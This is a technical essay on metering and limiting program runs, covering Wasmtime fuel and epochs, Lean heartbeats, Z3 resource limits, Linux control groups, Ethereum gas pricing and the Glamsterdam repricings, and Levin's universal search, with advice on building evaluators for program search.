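Wasmtime guarantees that a run stays within its fuel, but to save time it doesn't keep the recorded total exact when a program traps, or crashes. This matters to an evaluator that includes fuel use in a score. The documentation advises hosts that need precise figures not to rely on the total from a crashed run.

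### Epochs

Constantly updating a counter slows a program down, so Wasmtime offers a faster mechanism called epoch interruption. The host chooses the length of an epoch, such as one millisecond, and raises a single global counter once per epoch. Each run has a deadline expressed as a value of that counter. The compiled program compares the counter with its deadline whenever it enters a function or jumps back to the start of a loop. This takes less work than constant updates because the program only reads a number that rarely changes.

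Epoch-based interruption ran about twice as fast as fuel on some workloads when cfallin proposed it in *Add epoch-based interruption* (2022). One of them was SpiderMonkey, a JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly, whose machine code took up 54 MB without metering, 68 MB with fuel and 62 MB with epochs. According to the current documentation, epochs are up to two or three times faster than fuel in some measurements. Compared with no metering, epochs cause a slowdown of around 10% according to the guide, and 14.4% on a SpiderMonkey benchmark according to the API documentation.

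With an epoch deadline, the host loses determinism because the cutoff depends on wall-clock time. A candidate near the limit may finish on one run and time out on the next. The tick length also limits how precise the deadline can be. If the host raises the counter every 100 milliseconds and sets the deadline one tick ahead, a run that starts just before a tick gets almost no time. To guarantee every candidate at least a second, the host must set the deadline 11 ticks ahead, which gives each run between 1 and 1.1 seconds.

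Epochs can also overrun, because an instruction such as `memory.copy` checks the deadline only once, before it starts. Wasmtime's documentation gives the extreme case of a program that copies 128 GiB in one instruction. At 10 gigabytes a second, that would take about 14 seconds, and nothing could interrupt it. The documentation recommends limiting the program's memory, which limits the size of a copy.

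Neither fuel nor epochs can stop a program that is blocked in a call to the host. If the program calls a host function that sleeps for an hour, it executes no WebAssembly during that time, so it uses no fuel and reaches no deadline check. The usual solution is to write such host functions to yield control while they wait, so that the host can apply an ordinary timeout.

Wasmtime's developers are working on a method with even less overhead. The program reads from a particular page of memory at the points where it would otherwise check the epoch. To interrupt the program, the host makes that page inaccessible, and the next read causes a fault that Wasmtime catches. The overhead is 2.8% on the same SpiderMonkey benchmark. The method is just as non-deterministic as epochs.

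Wasmtime's developers use both established methods. According to Wasmtime's *Enum Timeout*, part of the code that tests Wasmtime on randomly generated programs, a test can limit a program either by fuel or by an epoch deadline. A program search faces much the same choice, and fuel seems better whenever somebody will have to reproduce the search's scores. Running at half the speed would halve the number of candidates evaluated, but that is a smaller problem than having results that depend on the server's load, which makes a search hard to debug.

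### Lean's heartbeats

A correct proof should not fail because a server is slow or busy. The proof assistant Lean therefore limits heartbeats instead of time.

Dorais (2021), in *Heartbeats*, asked on Lean's public chat what a heartbeat measures. Mario Carneiro replied that it stands in for time but is more deterministic. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defined one heartbeat as a thousand allocations of small objects in memory. Counting allocations is a sensible proxy for time because a proof assistant spends much of its time building and rebuilding expressions, each of which needs memory. The usual limit is 200,000 heartbeats, or 200 million small allocations.

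The count restarts at each command, such as a definition or a theorem. A long proof that exceeds the limit may pass once its author splits it into lemmas, because each lemma gets its own budget. This suits mathematicians, who should split long proofs anyway, but the limit does not bound the time needed for a whole file.

Heartbeats are a poor measure of memory use. A user with 16 GB of RAM asked whether to allow about 10 KB per heartbeat, and de Moura answered that it depends on the program. One that allocates and frees small objects in a loop uses many heartbeats and little memory, while one that creates a few huge arrays does the opposite. A measurement can also miss work done on another thread, because Lean counts allocations separately for each thread, as Kyle Miller pointed out in a 2023 discussion on the Lean Zulip chat.

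Lean's internal counter uses units a thousand times smaller than those of the user's setting, according to its API documentation, so anyone who copies a raw measurement into the setting makes the limit a thousand times too high. It can also be unclear which limit applies. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases*, described a definition that failed at 200,000 heartbeats although he had set the limit to a million on the command line and to a billion in the file.

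The same proof uses a different number of heartbeats when the library it depends on changes. A tool in Lean's mathematics library counts the heartbeats a declaration uses and suggests a limit by doubling 200,000 until the result is large enough. According to its documentation, authors should not set the limit as low as possible, because someone else's unrelated change could then push the proof over it.

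### Z3's resource limit

Z3 is a solver that takes a logical formula and tries either to find values that make it true or to prove that none exist. Program verifiers send it thousands of such queries, and some of them would run practically forever. In 2015 Bjorner, in *adding rlimit resource limit facility*, gave Z3 a way to cancel a query that was meant not to depend on the platform. The core of it is a counter:

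```
bool reslimit::inc() {
    ++m_count;
    return m_count <= m_limit;
}
```

Parts of the solver call this function as they work and give up when it returns false. A limit of 0 means no limit.

Dafny, a programming language whose verifier relies on Z3, reports these counts to its users because running time depends on the processor's changing clock speed and on other programs. Its documentation prints the output of two runs that verify the same small method in separate batches. Three of the batches show the difference:

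| Batch | Resource count in both runs | Time in one run | Time in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63,182 | 134 ms | 130 ms |
| 5 | 169,237 | 136 ms | 123 ms |
| 6 | 63,494 | 84 ms | 94 ms |

The counts are identical even though the times differ. But batch 5 uses 2.7 times as many units as batch 4 in about the same time, so the count is a poor guide to how long a query will take. Dafny's documentation guarantees identical counts only for the same build of Z3 on the same platform, which is less than Bjorner was aiming for.

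Even this promise is easy to break. F*, another language for verified programs, sets a Z3 resource limit on every query. Its tutorial adds one badly chosen assumption to a simple proof about factorials, and the proof, which used to take a few milliseconds, hits the limit after 5.6 seconds. With the limit doubled, it fails after 14 seconds. The same proof then succeeds when tried once more, and in a test with five attempts it succeeded four times. Z3 is deterministic only if it has received exactly the same input, and a second attempt in the same session starts from a different state. An evaluator should therefore run each candidate in a fresh process, whichever deterministic meter it uses.

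Z3's resource count corresponds poorly to running time because Z3 uses the same counter for operations in very different algorithms, as Lopes (2020) explained in *Limit Z3 without timeouts*. One query may use up its limit while Z3 is still simplifying the formula, and another may reach the main search, where a unit takes a different amount of time. With the same limit, one query might stop after ten seconds and another after a minute.

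Those developers worked on the Clang static analyser, part of the LLVM compiler project. It looks for bugs in C and C++ programs without running them, and uses Z3 to discard reports of bugs that could never occur in practice. Each query had a limit of 15 seconds, but a few bad groups of reports could still hold up an entire analysis. LLVM's *Taming Z3 query times* aimed to rely on the resource limit alone and gathered data from more than 200 projects. The data showed no useful correlation between resource count and time. Most queries took between 20 and 50 milliseconds, but some ran for over an hour and barely raised the counter. A deterministic limit could not stop those, so the proposal combined it with a time limit.

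In a simulation on 471,489 groups of reports, a simplified version of the proposal cut the total time spent in Z3 from 4.2 hours to 1.6. It changed the outcome for 310 groups, 210 of them because of the limit on a single query's time, 49 because of the limit on a group's total time and 51 because of the resource limit. To imitate a busy machine, the developer then varied each query's time at random by up to 10%, and only one to four outcomes changed per repetition.

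In July 2024, LLVM's *Harden safeguards for Z3 query times* (2024) set default limits of 300 milliseconds and 400,000 resource units per query, and 700 milliseconds per group. A user later reported that identical runs, even on very small projects, produced different sets of bug reports, and called this a dealbreaker. The differences persisted with both time limits off, although the remaining limit, on resource units, was supposed to be deterministic. They disappeared only with all three limits off, at least in the runs the user compared. The original developer replied, fairly, that the old 15-second limit had caused differences too, but the simulation had clearly been too optimistic.

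Another solver, cvc5, has the same kind of counter and the same weakness. According to cvc5's documentation, its developers want the count to grow with running time, linearly if possible. The solver checks its per-query time limit when it raises the counter, so it can overrun the limit if a subroutine runs for a long time without using resources, according to cvc5's *Resource limits*. Waiting for a safe point to stop lets the solver return "unknown" and take the next query, whereas a solver killed by an outside process has to start again from nothing.

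A reasonable arrangement is to let a deterministic counter decide the outcome and to add a clock with a much more generous limit outside the program. If the clock stops a run, the evaluator can record this separately and repeat the run on an idle machine. Timeouts that depend on machine load then stay rare and visible.

### CPU time and child processes

Other programs running on the machine affect CPU time less than wall-clock time. If another program takes the processor away for a second, the candidate's wall-clock time grows by a second but its CPU time hardly changes. The operating system counts CPU time and can stop any native code. CPU time still varies with the speed of the processor and with how other programs use the caches and memory they share with the candidate. A blocked process uses almost no CPU time, so a candidate that waits forever for a network reply will never reach a CPU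 limit.

The serious errors come from programs that start other programs. On Linux, a parent process can ask for the CPU time of its children, but the total includes only children that have ended and whose exit the parent has collected. If a candidate starts a helper and exits after one second, the evaluator records one second, even if the helper computes for another minute. The traditional Unix limit on CPU time has a similar gap because it applies to each process separately. With a limit of ten seconds, a candidate that starts nine helpers can use a hundred seconds in total. If the evaluator kills only the main process, the helpers keep running and slow down the next candidate, which makes its measurement wrong too.

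In *Reliable Benchmarking* (2019), a paper on measuring solvers and verifiers, Dirk Beyer, Stefan Löwe and Philipp Wendler found that existing methods and benchmarking tools were prone to such errors. Their tool, BenchExec, uses control groups, a feature of the Linux kernel. The evaluator puts the candidate into a group before running it, and every process the candidate creates, directly or indirectly, belongs to the same group. The kernel adds up the CPU time of the whole group, including processes that have already ended, and the evaluator can kill all the members together.

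This is worth doing in program search even when the candidates' own code doesn't start helpers, because a numerical library may start one thread per processor core on its own. On a machine with 16 cores, such a candidate can use 16 seconds of CPU time in one second of wall-clock time, and an evaluator that measures only wall-clock time will rate it as fast.

### A one-second alarm

The simplest wall-clock cutoff on Unix is an alarm. A process sets a timer in the kernel, which sends the process a signal after a given number of seconds. When the signal arrives, code called a signal handler runs.

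Sasanka and Krommydas (2019), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic and Guided Discovery of Algorithms*, used an alarm of this kind. Their system assembles small Python programs at random, mutates the successful ones and tests them on problems such as sorting a list. It runs each candidate using Python's `exec()` function, with a time limit such as one second. They concede that this may look crude, but point out that microprocessors and spacecraft similarly use watchdog timers to recover from unforeseen hangs.

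Their candidates have at most 14 statements and work on lists of at most about 200 numbers, so one that terminates normally needs a tiny fraction of a second. The timeout is so much longer that even a busy machine will rarely cut off a candidate that would have finished. But a search step takes only about 7 milliseconds on average for a set of related problems, so each timeout wastes as much time as about 140 steps take.

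Sasanka and Krommydas therefore try to prevent endless loops. A Python loop over a list never ends if its body keeps adding to that list, so their system loops over a fixed copy. It also rejects any program that contains recursion. The search runs as 112 parallel processes that exchange solutions after every round, and a process that has had too many timeouts ends its round early so the others don't have to wait.

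An alarm set inside Python can take effect late, because Python runs the signal handler only between its own instructions. Their restricted language mostly hides this problem. A single call such as `sum(range(10**11))`, which does all its work in compiled C code, delays the handler until the sum is complete, many minutes later. A separate process can kill the candidate without waiting for the call to finish. That process should measure elapsed time with a monotonic clock, which only moves forward, because the ordinary system clock can jump when the computer corrects it.

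### Keeping the meter out of the candidate's reach

The alarm in that system runs in the same process as the candidates, which is safe only because their language gives them no way to interfere with it. The language has arithmetic, comparisons, conditionals, loops over lists and a few list operations, but no way to import a module or catch an exception. If the candidates were unrestricted Python run in the same way, one could cancel the alarm, catch the exception the handler raises to stop it, or replace the function the evaluator uses to read the time.

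None of this requires intent, because the search also keeps programs that score well through a flaw in the scoring. Sasanka and Krommydas saw this happen with their tests. They had forgotten to include the constant 1 in the language, and the search made its own by dividing the last number of a list by itself. This fails if the number is zero, but for some problems the test lists never ended in a zero. When they added lists that consisted only of zeros, the search switched to dividing the length of the list by itself, which always works because the lists are never empty. They describe the relationship between the search and the tests as adversarial. A time limit is also a test, so if some change to a program's text would extend the limit or shorten the measured time, slow candidates with the change will outscore slow candidates without it.

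Proof assistants deliberately let a file change its own deterministic limits. In Lean, a line in the file can raise the heartbeat limit or remove it by setting it to 0. Dorais did the latter while moving code from an older version, when he only cared about getting it to work. F* similarly lets a source file multiply Z3's resource limit. This is convenient for people writing proofs, but an evaluator that scores proofs written by a search cannot use these limits as its budget, because the candidate sets them. The evaluator has to reject files that contain such options or, more reliably, limit the whole process from outside.

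Wasmtime properly separates the candidate from the mechanism that limits it. The candidate is a WebAssembly program, which can use only its own memory and the functions that the host provides. The host sets the fuel or the deadline, and Wasmtime inserts the checks when it compiles the program. According to the API documentation, WebAssembly code cannot avoid the deadline check, and hosts can safely use it to limit untrusted code. The host still has to be careful about which functions it provides. A function that let the candidate add fuel would defeat the fuel limit, and one that gives access to a precise clock can let information leak.

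For native code, the evaluator needs the operating system's help to draw the same boundary. It should run as a separate process under a different user account, so that the candidate has no permission to signal it or change its files. The candidate must run in a control group that it cannot leave or reconfigure. The evaluator should take the measurements and write the score itself, ignoring any running time or step count that the candidate reports. The limit should be set in the evaluator's own configuration, because the search can change a limit set in any script it is allowed to edit.

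## Pricing each operation: gas on Ethereum

Ethereum cannot use a clock to stop a program. Each node (a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger) runs every contract call itself, and a clock might stop a call on a slow node but not on a fast one, so their ledgers would no longer match. Gas avoids this because it depends only on which operations the program executes. Contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), and all nodes follow the same rules for how much gas each EVM operation uses.

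A plain step count would also be deterministic, but it would count an addition the same as a write to permanent storage, which changes data that every node keeps on disk. On Ethereum, the addition uses 3 units of gas and the write uses thousands. Senders pay for gas in ether, Ethereum's currency. *GASOL* (2019), which presents a tool for analysing contracts' gas use, notes that having to pay also discourages senders from taking up too much storage. Below, the price of an operation means the number of gas units it uses, not what a unit costs in ether, which the sender and the market settle.

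### Enough gas, and too little

A transaction is a signed request to transfer ether or call a contract. The sender specifies a gas limit, which is the most gas the transaction may use, and the price in ether they offer per unit of gas. Wallets usually set the limit by testing the transaction on a single node first and adding a margin to the gas it used.

Before any contract code runs, the node deducts 21,000 gas, the base amount for a transaction. Then, as it executes each operation, it deducts the gas set for that operation. Suppose a contract keeps two counters in permanent storage, A at 41 and B at 7, and a call adds 1 to each. On Ethereum's main network in early December 2026, reading a stored number for the first time in a transaction uses 2,100 gas, and overwriting it afterwards uses 2,900. The addition and the other small operations use 12 per counter. The table shows this call with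 two gas limits.

| Step | Gas used | Left, from a limit of 35,000 | Left, from a limit of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic price | 21,000 | 14,000 | 9,000 |
| Read A and add 1 | 2,112 | 11,888 | 6,888 |
| Write 42 to A | 2,900 | 8,988 | 3,988 |
| Read B and add 1 | 2,112 | 6,876 | 1,876 |
| Write 8 to B | 2,900 | 3,976 | Out of gas |

With a limit of 35,000, the call succeeds after using 31,024 gas, and the sender doesn't pay for the remaining 3,976. With a limit of 30,000, the call reaches the last write 1,024 gas short. The node stops and undoes every change the contract made, so A is 41 again even though the write to A had succeeded. The sender pays for all 30,000 units, including the 1,876 that remained before the last write. At 2 billionths of an ether per unit, the failed call costs 0.00006 ether and the successful one about 0.000062.

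Undoing the changes protects the contract's data. Otherwise, a contract that subtracted a payment from one balance and ran out of gas before adding it to another would destroy money. Keeping the fee protects the nodes, which have done nearly all the work of a successful call by the time a call fails. If failed calls were free, anyone could keep the whole network busy with endless loops. According to *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (Yang, Murray and colleagues, 2019), the failed transaction also stays in the blockchain as proof that the nodes attempted it.

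### The transaction limit and the block limit

The sender's gas limit mainly protects the sender, because a buggy contract cannot use more than that amount. It does little for the network, since an attacker can set a high limit and send many transactions. The block limit protects the nodes by capping the total gas used by all transactions in a block. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. The block limit was about 45 million gas in October 2025 and rose to about 60 million around the Fusaka upgrade that December.

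Until the Fusaka upgrade, which the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 7* (2025) dated to 3 December, one transaction could use up a whole block. According to *Fusaka Update* (Wahrstätter, 2025), such transactions could help an attacker overload the nodes, and they prevented nodes from running transactions in parallel. An eight-core processor can use only one core to run a block that contains a single huge transaction. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal, EIP-7825, therefore capped the gas limit of any transaction at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. A full block of 60 million gas now has to contain at least four transactions.

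Unlike a transaction that runs out of gas, one with a gas limit above the cap is invalid, so nodes reject it without running it and the sender pays nothing. Most transactions were already far below the cap, but Wahrstätter warned that scripts that batch many operations might have to split them up. Running out of gas undoes only the transaction in which it happens, so if somebody splits a batch into three transactions and the second fails, the changes from the first remain.

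### The attacks of 2016

None of these limits bounds time. Suppose that operation i uses gᵢ units of gas and takes tᵢ seconds on some node. A block with a limit of G can then keep that node busy for as long as

G × max (tᵢ / gᵢ)

seconds, where the maximum is over all operations. One operation with a price far too low therefore determines the worst case, however accurate the other prices are. A contract that consists mostly of that operation breaks no rule.

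In 2016, attackers used EXTCODESIZE, an operation that returns the length of another account's code. Each call used only 20 gas, although the node might have to fetch the information from disk. Chen, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* that the attackers' transactions made nodes execute it roughly 50,000 times per block. These calls used only about a million gas, but nodes took so long to process the blocks that the network handled fewer transactions. Yang and colleagues place the trouble between blocks 2.3 million and 2.46 million, a period of nearly a month.

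It ended with EIP-150, an upgrade in October 2016 that raised the gas charged for EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700, so a million gas was enough for 1,428 uses of that instruction instead of 50,000. The upgrade also raised the charge for reading an account's balance from 20 to 400 and for reading a stored value from 50 to 200. It stopped contracts from passing on more than 63/64 of their remaining gas when they call another contract.

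The repricing probably helped more by limiting how many calls fit in a block than by raising the attacker's fee. At the ether price and typical gas fee that Chen and colleagues give for August 2017, 50,000 calls would have cost about $6 before the change and $210 after it. An attacker with some money could have paid $210 per block for quite a few blocks. But after the change the calls would have needed 35 million gas, many times what a block could then hold.

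A second attack used the operation SUICIDE, since renamed SELFDESTRUCT. It removed a contract and sent its remaining ether to another account, creating that account if it did not exist. The operation used no gas, and the attackers ran it in loops to create about 19 million accounts, which every node had to store. The new price was 5,000 gas, plus 25,000 if the operation created an account, and newer versions of the node software could delete the useless accounts.

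The damage here was different because a new account takes up disk space until somebody removes it, whereas a slow block delays each node only once. A price based only on how long an operation takes would not account for most of that disk use.

### Why a fixed price goes out of date

The Ethereum Foundation originally timed operations on a benchmark machine and set prices so that one unit of gas corresponded to about one microsecond. Yang and colleagues tested this correspondence by replaying more than two million blocks from after EIP-150 on a powerful server and an ordinary desktop computer, timing every operation.

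On the server, the operation BLOCKHASH, which returns the identifier of a recent block, took an average of 34 microseconds per unit of gas. The median was 0.11 microseconds, so most calls were very fast and a minority were extremely slow. Reading a stored value averaged 0.92 microseconds per unit, close to the intended figure, but the median was 0.03. The node keeps some data in memory and has to fetch the rest from disk, so the same operation can be fast or slow depending on what ran before it. A single price can fit the average or the worst case but not both. Ordinary use mostly stays near the average, but an attacker can force slow reads by requesting values that nobody has used for months.

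Yang and colleagues concluded that the gas prices favoured powerful machines over modest ones. This is awkward for a network meant to let ordinary people run nodes, because it has to leave enough time for the slowest machine it is designed to support.

Chen and colleagues measured each operation in isolation. They took the function that executes it out of Ethereum's Go software and ran it millions of times on random inputs, covering the different paths through its code. Signed and unsigned division have the same gas price, but 50 million unsigned divisions took 10.4 seconds and 50 million signed ones took 45. They found the reason in the source code, where an unsigned division needs at most 4 calculations with large integers and a signed one needs up to 11.

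An attacker would gain little from a factor of four. The measurements also covered only processor time, although the 2016 attacks had worked through the disk. But Chen and colleagues concluded more generally that a fixed price list may always contain operations worth exploiting, because the resources an operation uses depend on things that keep changing. This seems right. Prices can stop fitting when a programmer speeds up a function, people buy faster disks, or the stored data grows.

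They proposed raising an operation's price steeply when it runs much more often than it used to, so that an attack soon becomes too expensive to continue. The settings would be stored in a special contract, where developers could change them without issuing new node software. In tests on a private blockchain, the mechanism stopped known and unknown attacks and used hardly any extra gas for ordinary users.

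A private test can't show how the mechanism would treat a contract that suddenly becomes popular for good reasons, since legitimate popularity also makes some operations much more frequent. Senders would also face a new problem, because a gas limit that was sufficient in the wallet's trial run may be too low if prices rise between signing the transaction and running it in a block. Ethereum has kept fixed prices for its operations and changes them in upgrades.

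### Searching for the meter's errors

In *Broken Metre* (2020), Daniel Perez and Benjamin Livshits automated an attacker's search for contracts that run slowly for the gas they use. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that mutates and recombines its best candidates, and scored each contract by its running time relative to its gas use. It found contracts that were much slower for their gas than ordinary ones.

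This is a program search that maximizes the error in the meter. All its candidates are legal and stay within their gas limits. Because it runs whole contracts, it can also find slowdowns that timing one operation at a time can miss. If an operation is slow only after certain others, perhaps because they have pushed its data out of memory, a contract with that combination scores better and survives, even if nobody understood the cause beforehand.

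An ordinary program search under a priced budget faces a weaker form of the same pressure. Suppose an evaluator assigns one unit to every library call, including one that sorts a whole list. Candidates that do their work through sorting can then do more before the cutoff than candidates that use plain loops, so they will tend to win even if they take longer in real time. Sasanka and Krommydas's search found gaps in their test data without being instructed to, and there is no reason why gaps in a price list should be safer.

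Anyone who builds such an evaluator could therefore first run a search like Perez and Livshits's on it, with seconds per unit as the score. The highest-scoring programs show which prices to raise. If the search finds no underpriced operations, that is weaker evidence that the prices are right, since a longer search or different starting programs might have found some.

*GASOL* suggests a way to find instructions that use little or no gas, without measuring execution time. Its analysis can estimate both how many instructions a contract executes and how much gas it uses, and a very large number of instructions for very little gas is a warning sign. This check would probably have missed the EXTCODESIZE attack, which used an unremarkable number of slow instructions.

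### Prices based on measured speed

Wrong prices also keep the block limit lower than necessary in ordinary times. If nodes have T seconds to process a block, the limit cannot safely exceed T divided by the largest tᵢ / gᵢ, so the operation that takes the most time per unit of gas determines the limit for all the others. *Repricings* (Caspar and Ansgar, 2025) describes how developers had been raising the limit. They benchmarked all operations, made the slowest one faster, and raised the limit until the next slowest prevented further increases. Most operations could already have supported a much higher limit. Engineers had to spend their time on slow cases that were mostly artificial and would appear on the main network only during an attack. Caspar and Ansgar argued for correcting the relative prices instead, which they expected to give a large one-time gain.

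Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, does much of this. It anchors gas costs to the measured performance of clients, the programs that nodes run, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026). At a meeting on Svalbard in spring 2026, developers agreed on a block gas limit of at least 200 million after the upgrade (Beiko, *Soldøgn Interop Recap*, 2026).

The Glamsterdam upgrade has been running on Sepolia, a test network, since 6 October 2026. Developers postponed it on Hoodi, another test network, while they investigated how its new rules for pricing stored data would interact with contracts already on the main network. On 26 November they agreed to start it there on 15 December without changes, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). Hoodi's block gas limit will rise to 200 million at the same time,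 according to Chowdhary's *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (2026). As of early December, the main network has no date for the upgrade. Rahul Kothari of the Ethereum Foundation considers mid-January 2027 the earliest possibility, according to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum-Anleger müssen warten*.

The prices are meant to keep execution at 100 million gas per second or faster even in the worst case, according to *Scaling in Hegota*, an analysis of what the upgrade after Glamsterdam should change. Each unit of gas would then take at most 10 nanoseconds, a hundredth of the original microsecond. A new block is due every 12 seconds, and a block of 200 million gas would take at most about two seconds to execute, compared with 200 seconds at the original rate.

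The developers had also planned new prices for arithmetic and other computation, but these turned out to be unnecessary. The Ethereum Foundation reported that by June 2026 the developers had sped up the clients until all these operations ran fast enough at their existing prices.

Ethereum's stored data has grown and become slower to access, so the Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-8038* raises the price of reading and writing it. The proposal also changes the price of EXTCODESIZE, ten years after the attack. In preliminary figures, the first read of a stored value uses 3,000 gas instead of 2,100, and a first write to an existing entry uses 13,000 instead of 5,000. The two counters from the earlier example would then need about 26,000 gas together, on top of the basic price, and a limit of 35,000 would probably no longer be enough. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026)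 warns that wallets and other tools with a fixed maximum gas limit will break.

The price of a plain ether transfer had to stay at 21,000 gas, because some hardware wallets, small devices for storing keys, would stop working if it rose. At 100 million gas per second, a transfer may take 0.21 milliseconds. *Scaling in Hegota* concludes that repricing cannot raise the worst-case target any further, because a block full of transfers would still take as long as before. Only faster software or hardware could raise it.

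Most operations now use more gas than their running time justifies. About 62 operations and built-in functions could have lower gas prices, but 36 of those prices would fall below one unit, which is impossible because gas comes in whole numbers. According to *Scaling in Hegota*, such overpricing accounts for about 12.4% of the gas in a block, and new prices with a minimum of one unit would reduce this to 2.6%. The analysis nevertheless recommends leaving these prices alone, since a gain of roughly 10% would hardly justify changing 62 of them. That is sensible, because overpricing only wastes some capacity, which is less serious than the network stall that underpricing can cause.

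Even prices that are reasonable one by one can fail in combination. A block also has to travel across the network in time, so the number of bytes per unit of gas matters too. *Scaling in Hegota* compares several kinds of block with a block full of transfers, which carries 0.0105 bytes per unit:

| Contents of the block | Bytes per unit of gas | Compared with transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 0.0105 | 1.00 |
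| Reads of stored values | 0.0107 | 1.01 |
| Data attached to transactions | 0.0156 | 1.49 |
| Reads and attached data combined | 0.0236 | 2.25 |

The combination is worse than either part alone because Ethereum charges a lower rate for attached data when the transaction also does enough other work. In the analysis, this loophole lowers the highest safe block limit to about 302 million gas, compared with 422 million if transfers were the worst case.

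### A separate meter for new state

Faster clients do not solve the problem that the SUICIDE attack exposed. Every node keeps Ethereum's state (all its accounts, contracts and stored values) on disk after the block that created it. An early note on *EIP-8037* gives an example. If nodes have three seconds to execute a block at 10 million gas per second, the block limit is 30 million gas, and a full block can create three units of state. If an upgrade gives the nodes five seconds, the limit can rise to 50 million, but a full block can then create five units of state, even though the nodes' disks are no larger.

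EIP-8037 breaks this link by increasing the gas charged for new state and counting it separately from the gas for execution. Each new byte uses 1,530 gas. According to the constants in a client library on docs.rs, a new storage entry counts as 64 bytes and therefore uses 97,920 gas, up from about 20,000. A new account counts as 120 bytes and uses 183,600 gas. A transfer to an existing account still uses 21,000 gas, but one that creates the account will use 204,600 in total.

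The price of 1,530 gas per byte is based on a target of 120 GiB of new state per year at a block limit of 150 million gas. Ethereum adds about 2.63 million blocks a year, so the target allows about 49,000 new bytes per block. Those bytes use 75 million gas, which is half the block limit and the average use that Ethereum's fee rules target. At the same price, a limit of 200 million would correspond to growth of 160 GiB a year.

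The separate count also prevents a conflict with the cap on gas per transaction. A contract of 24 KiB, the largest Ethereum allowed before Glamsterdam, would use 37.6 million gas for its code alone. That is more than twice the cap of 2²⁴, so with a single count nobody could deploy such a contract.

The new price may not keep state growth near the target. A contribution to the forum discussion *EIP-8037* points out that nobody knows how strongly users will react. If they are willing to pay, state may grow faster than planned. *Failure modes in EIP-8037 and state-gas scaling* raises the concern that state creation could then take up a larger share of all gas and crowd out other uses.

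Elowsson, D'Amato and Silva (2025), in *EIP-8075*, propose to adjust the price automatically so that state grows by 250 MiB a day, or about 89 GiB a year. Like Chen and colleagues' mechanism, this makes the price depend on use. But the price responds to the number of bytes created, which is the quantity it is meant to limit, so there is no need to determine whether a heavily used operation is an attack. The proposal is still a draft. Glamsterdam has a fixed price, which the developers will have to recalculate when the block limit rises. For a limit of 450 million, *Scaling in Hegota* gives a price of about 4,600 gas per byte, three times Glamsterdam's, which has yet to reach the main network.

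## Setting the budget for a program search

If the gas assigned to each operation accurately reflects the resources it uses, an evaluator can measure what a candidate program uses, but someone still has to set each candidate's limit. Senders on Ethereum pay for their own gas, whereas candidates in a program search share the same machines, so a long run by one leaves less time for the rest. A day of computing can go to a few long runs or many short ones.

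A high time limit can slow the search considerably, because every endless loop runs until the limit. If one candidate in ten never stops and the others take half a second on average, a limit of B seconds gives an average of 0.45 + 0.1 × B seconds per candidate. At a limit of 5 seconds, one processor gets through about 91,000 candidates a day. At 60 seconds, it gets through about 13,400 and spends 93% of its time on endless loops. The higher limit is worthwhile only if some programs need between 5 and 60 seconds and are good enough to make up for trying 77,500 fewer candidates a day.

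### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin published a schedule in 1973 that avoids choosing a limit. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. In phase i, the search runs every program p whose length l(p) is at most i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps and checks any output. It stops at the first correct answer. If it finds none, the next phase restarts these programs with twice as many steps.

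In phase 20, a 5-bit program gets 32,768 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. Suppose a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps to solve the problem, including the check. It gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 512 in phase 19, so it doesn't finish until phase 20, when it gets 1,024.

The 20 phases up to that point take fewer than 2^21 steps in total, or about 2.1 million, if no program is the beginning of another, which a suitable encoding can guarantee. Phase i takes 2^i steps multiplied by the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all the programs it runs. With such an encoding, that sum is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) credits this analysis to Ray Solomonoff. If every string of bits were a program, the programs of each length would together take 2^i steps in phase i, and the 20 phases would take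 about 40 million.

A program finishes in the phase whose number is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, rounded up. One extra bit of length therefore delays it as much as doubling its running time. Levin's search gives shorter programs longer runs and never permanently abandons any program.

Running the right program directly would have taken 1,000 steps, so the search multiplied the work by about 2,000. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives a general bound of 2^l(p) times the running time of p, including the check, for a version that runs all programs in parallel. Working in phases adds at most a factor of four. The factor 2^l(p) does not depend on the size of the problem, so if some program factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, Levin's search also needs only a constant times n³, even if nobody knows that program. The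 search is optimal in this sense, but Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, stresses that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors completely.

The constant doubles with each bit of the program's length. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, and its constant is 2^100, or about 10^30. If that program solved the problem in 1,000 steps, a machine that executes a billion steps a second could need about 40 quadrillion years to find it.

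Hutter's algorithm removes the large factor. It looks for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the fastest program for which it has found such a proof. It takes at most five times the proved time, plus the effort of computing that time bound and a fixed amount for finding the proof. The fixed amount grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, so in practice it replaces the large factor as the obstacle.

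The schedule is still useful. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, roughly half the total time goes to the last and highest limit, so all the earlier attempts together take no longer than the final one. A search can also replace 2^(−l(p)) with its own estimate of how likely a program is to succeed, so that a candidate that seems half as likely to succeed as another gets half the time.

### Does a long run mean an endless one?

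A candidate that is still running after an hour may yet stop. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, rules out only some of the later stopping times. It proves that if a program of N bits is still running after 2^(2N + 2c + 1) steps, where c is a small constant that depends on the machine, it cannot stop later at an algorithmically random time, meaning a number whose binary digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. (The abstract gives a threshold of 2^(N + constant), but the proof needs the 2N.)

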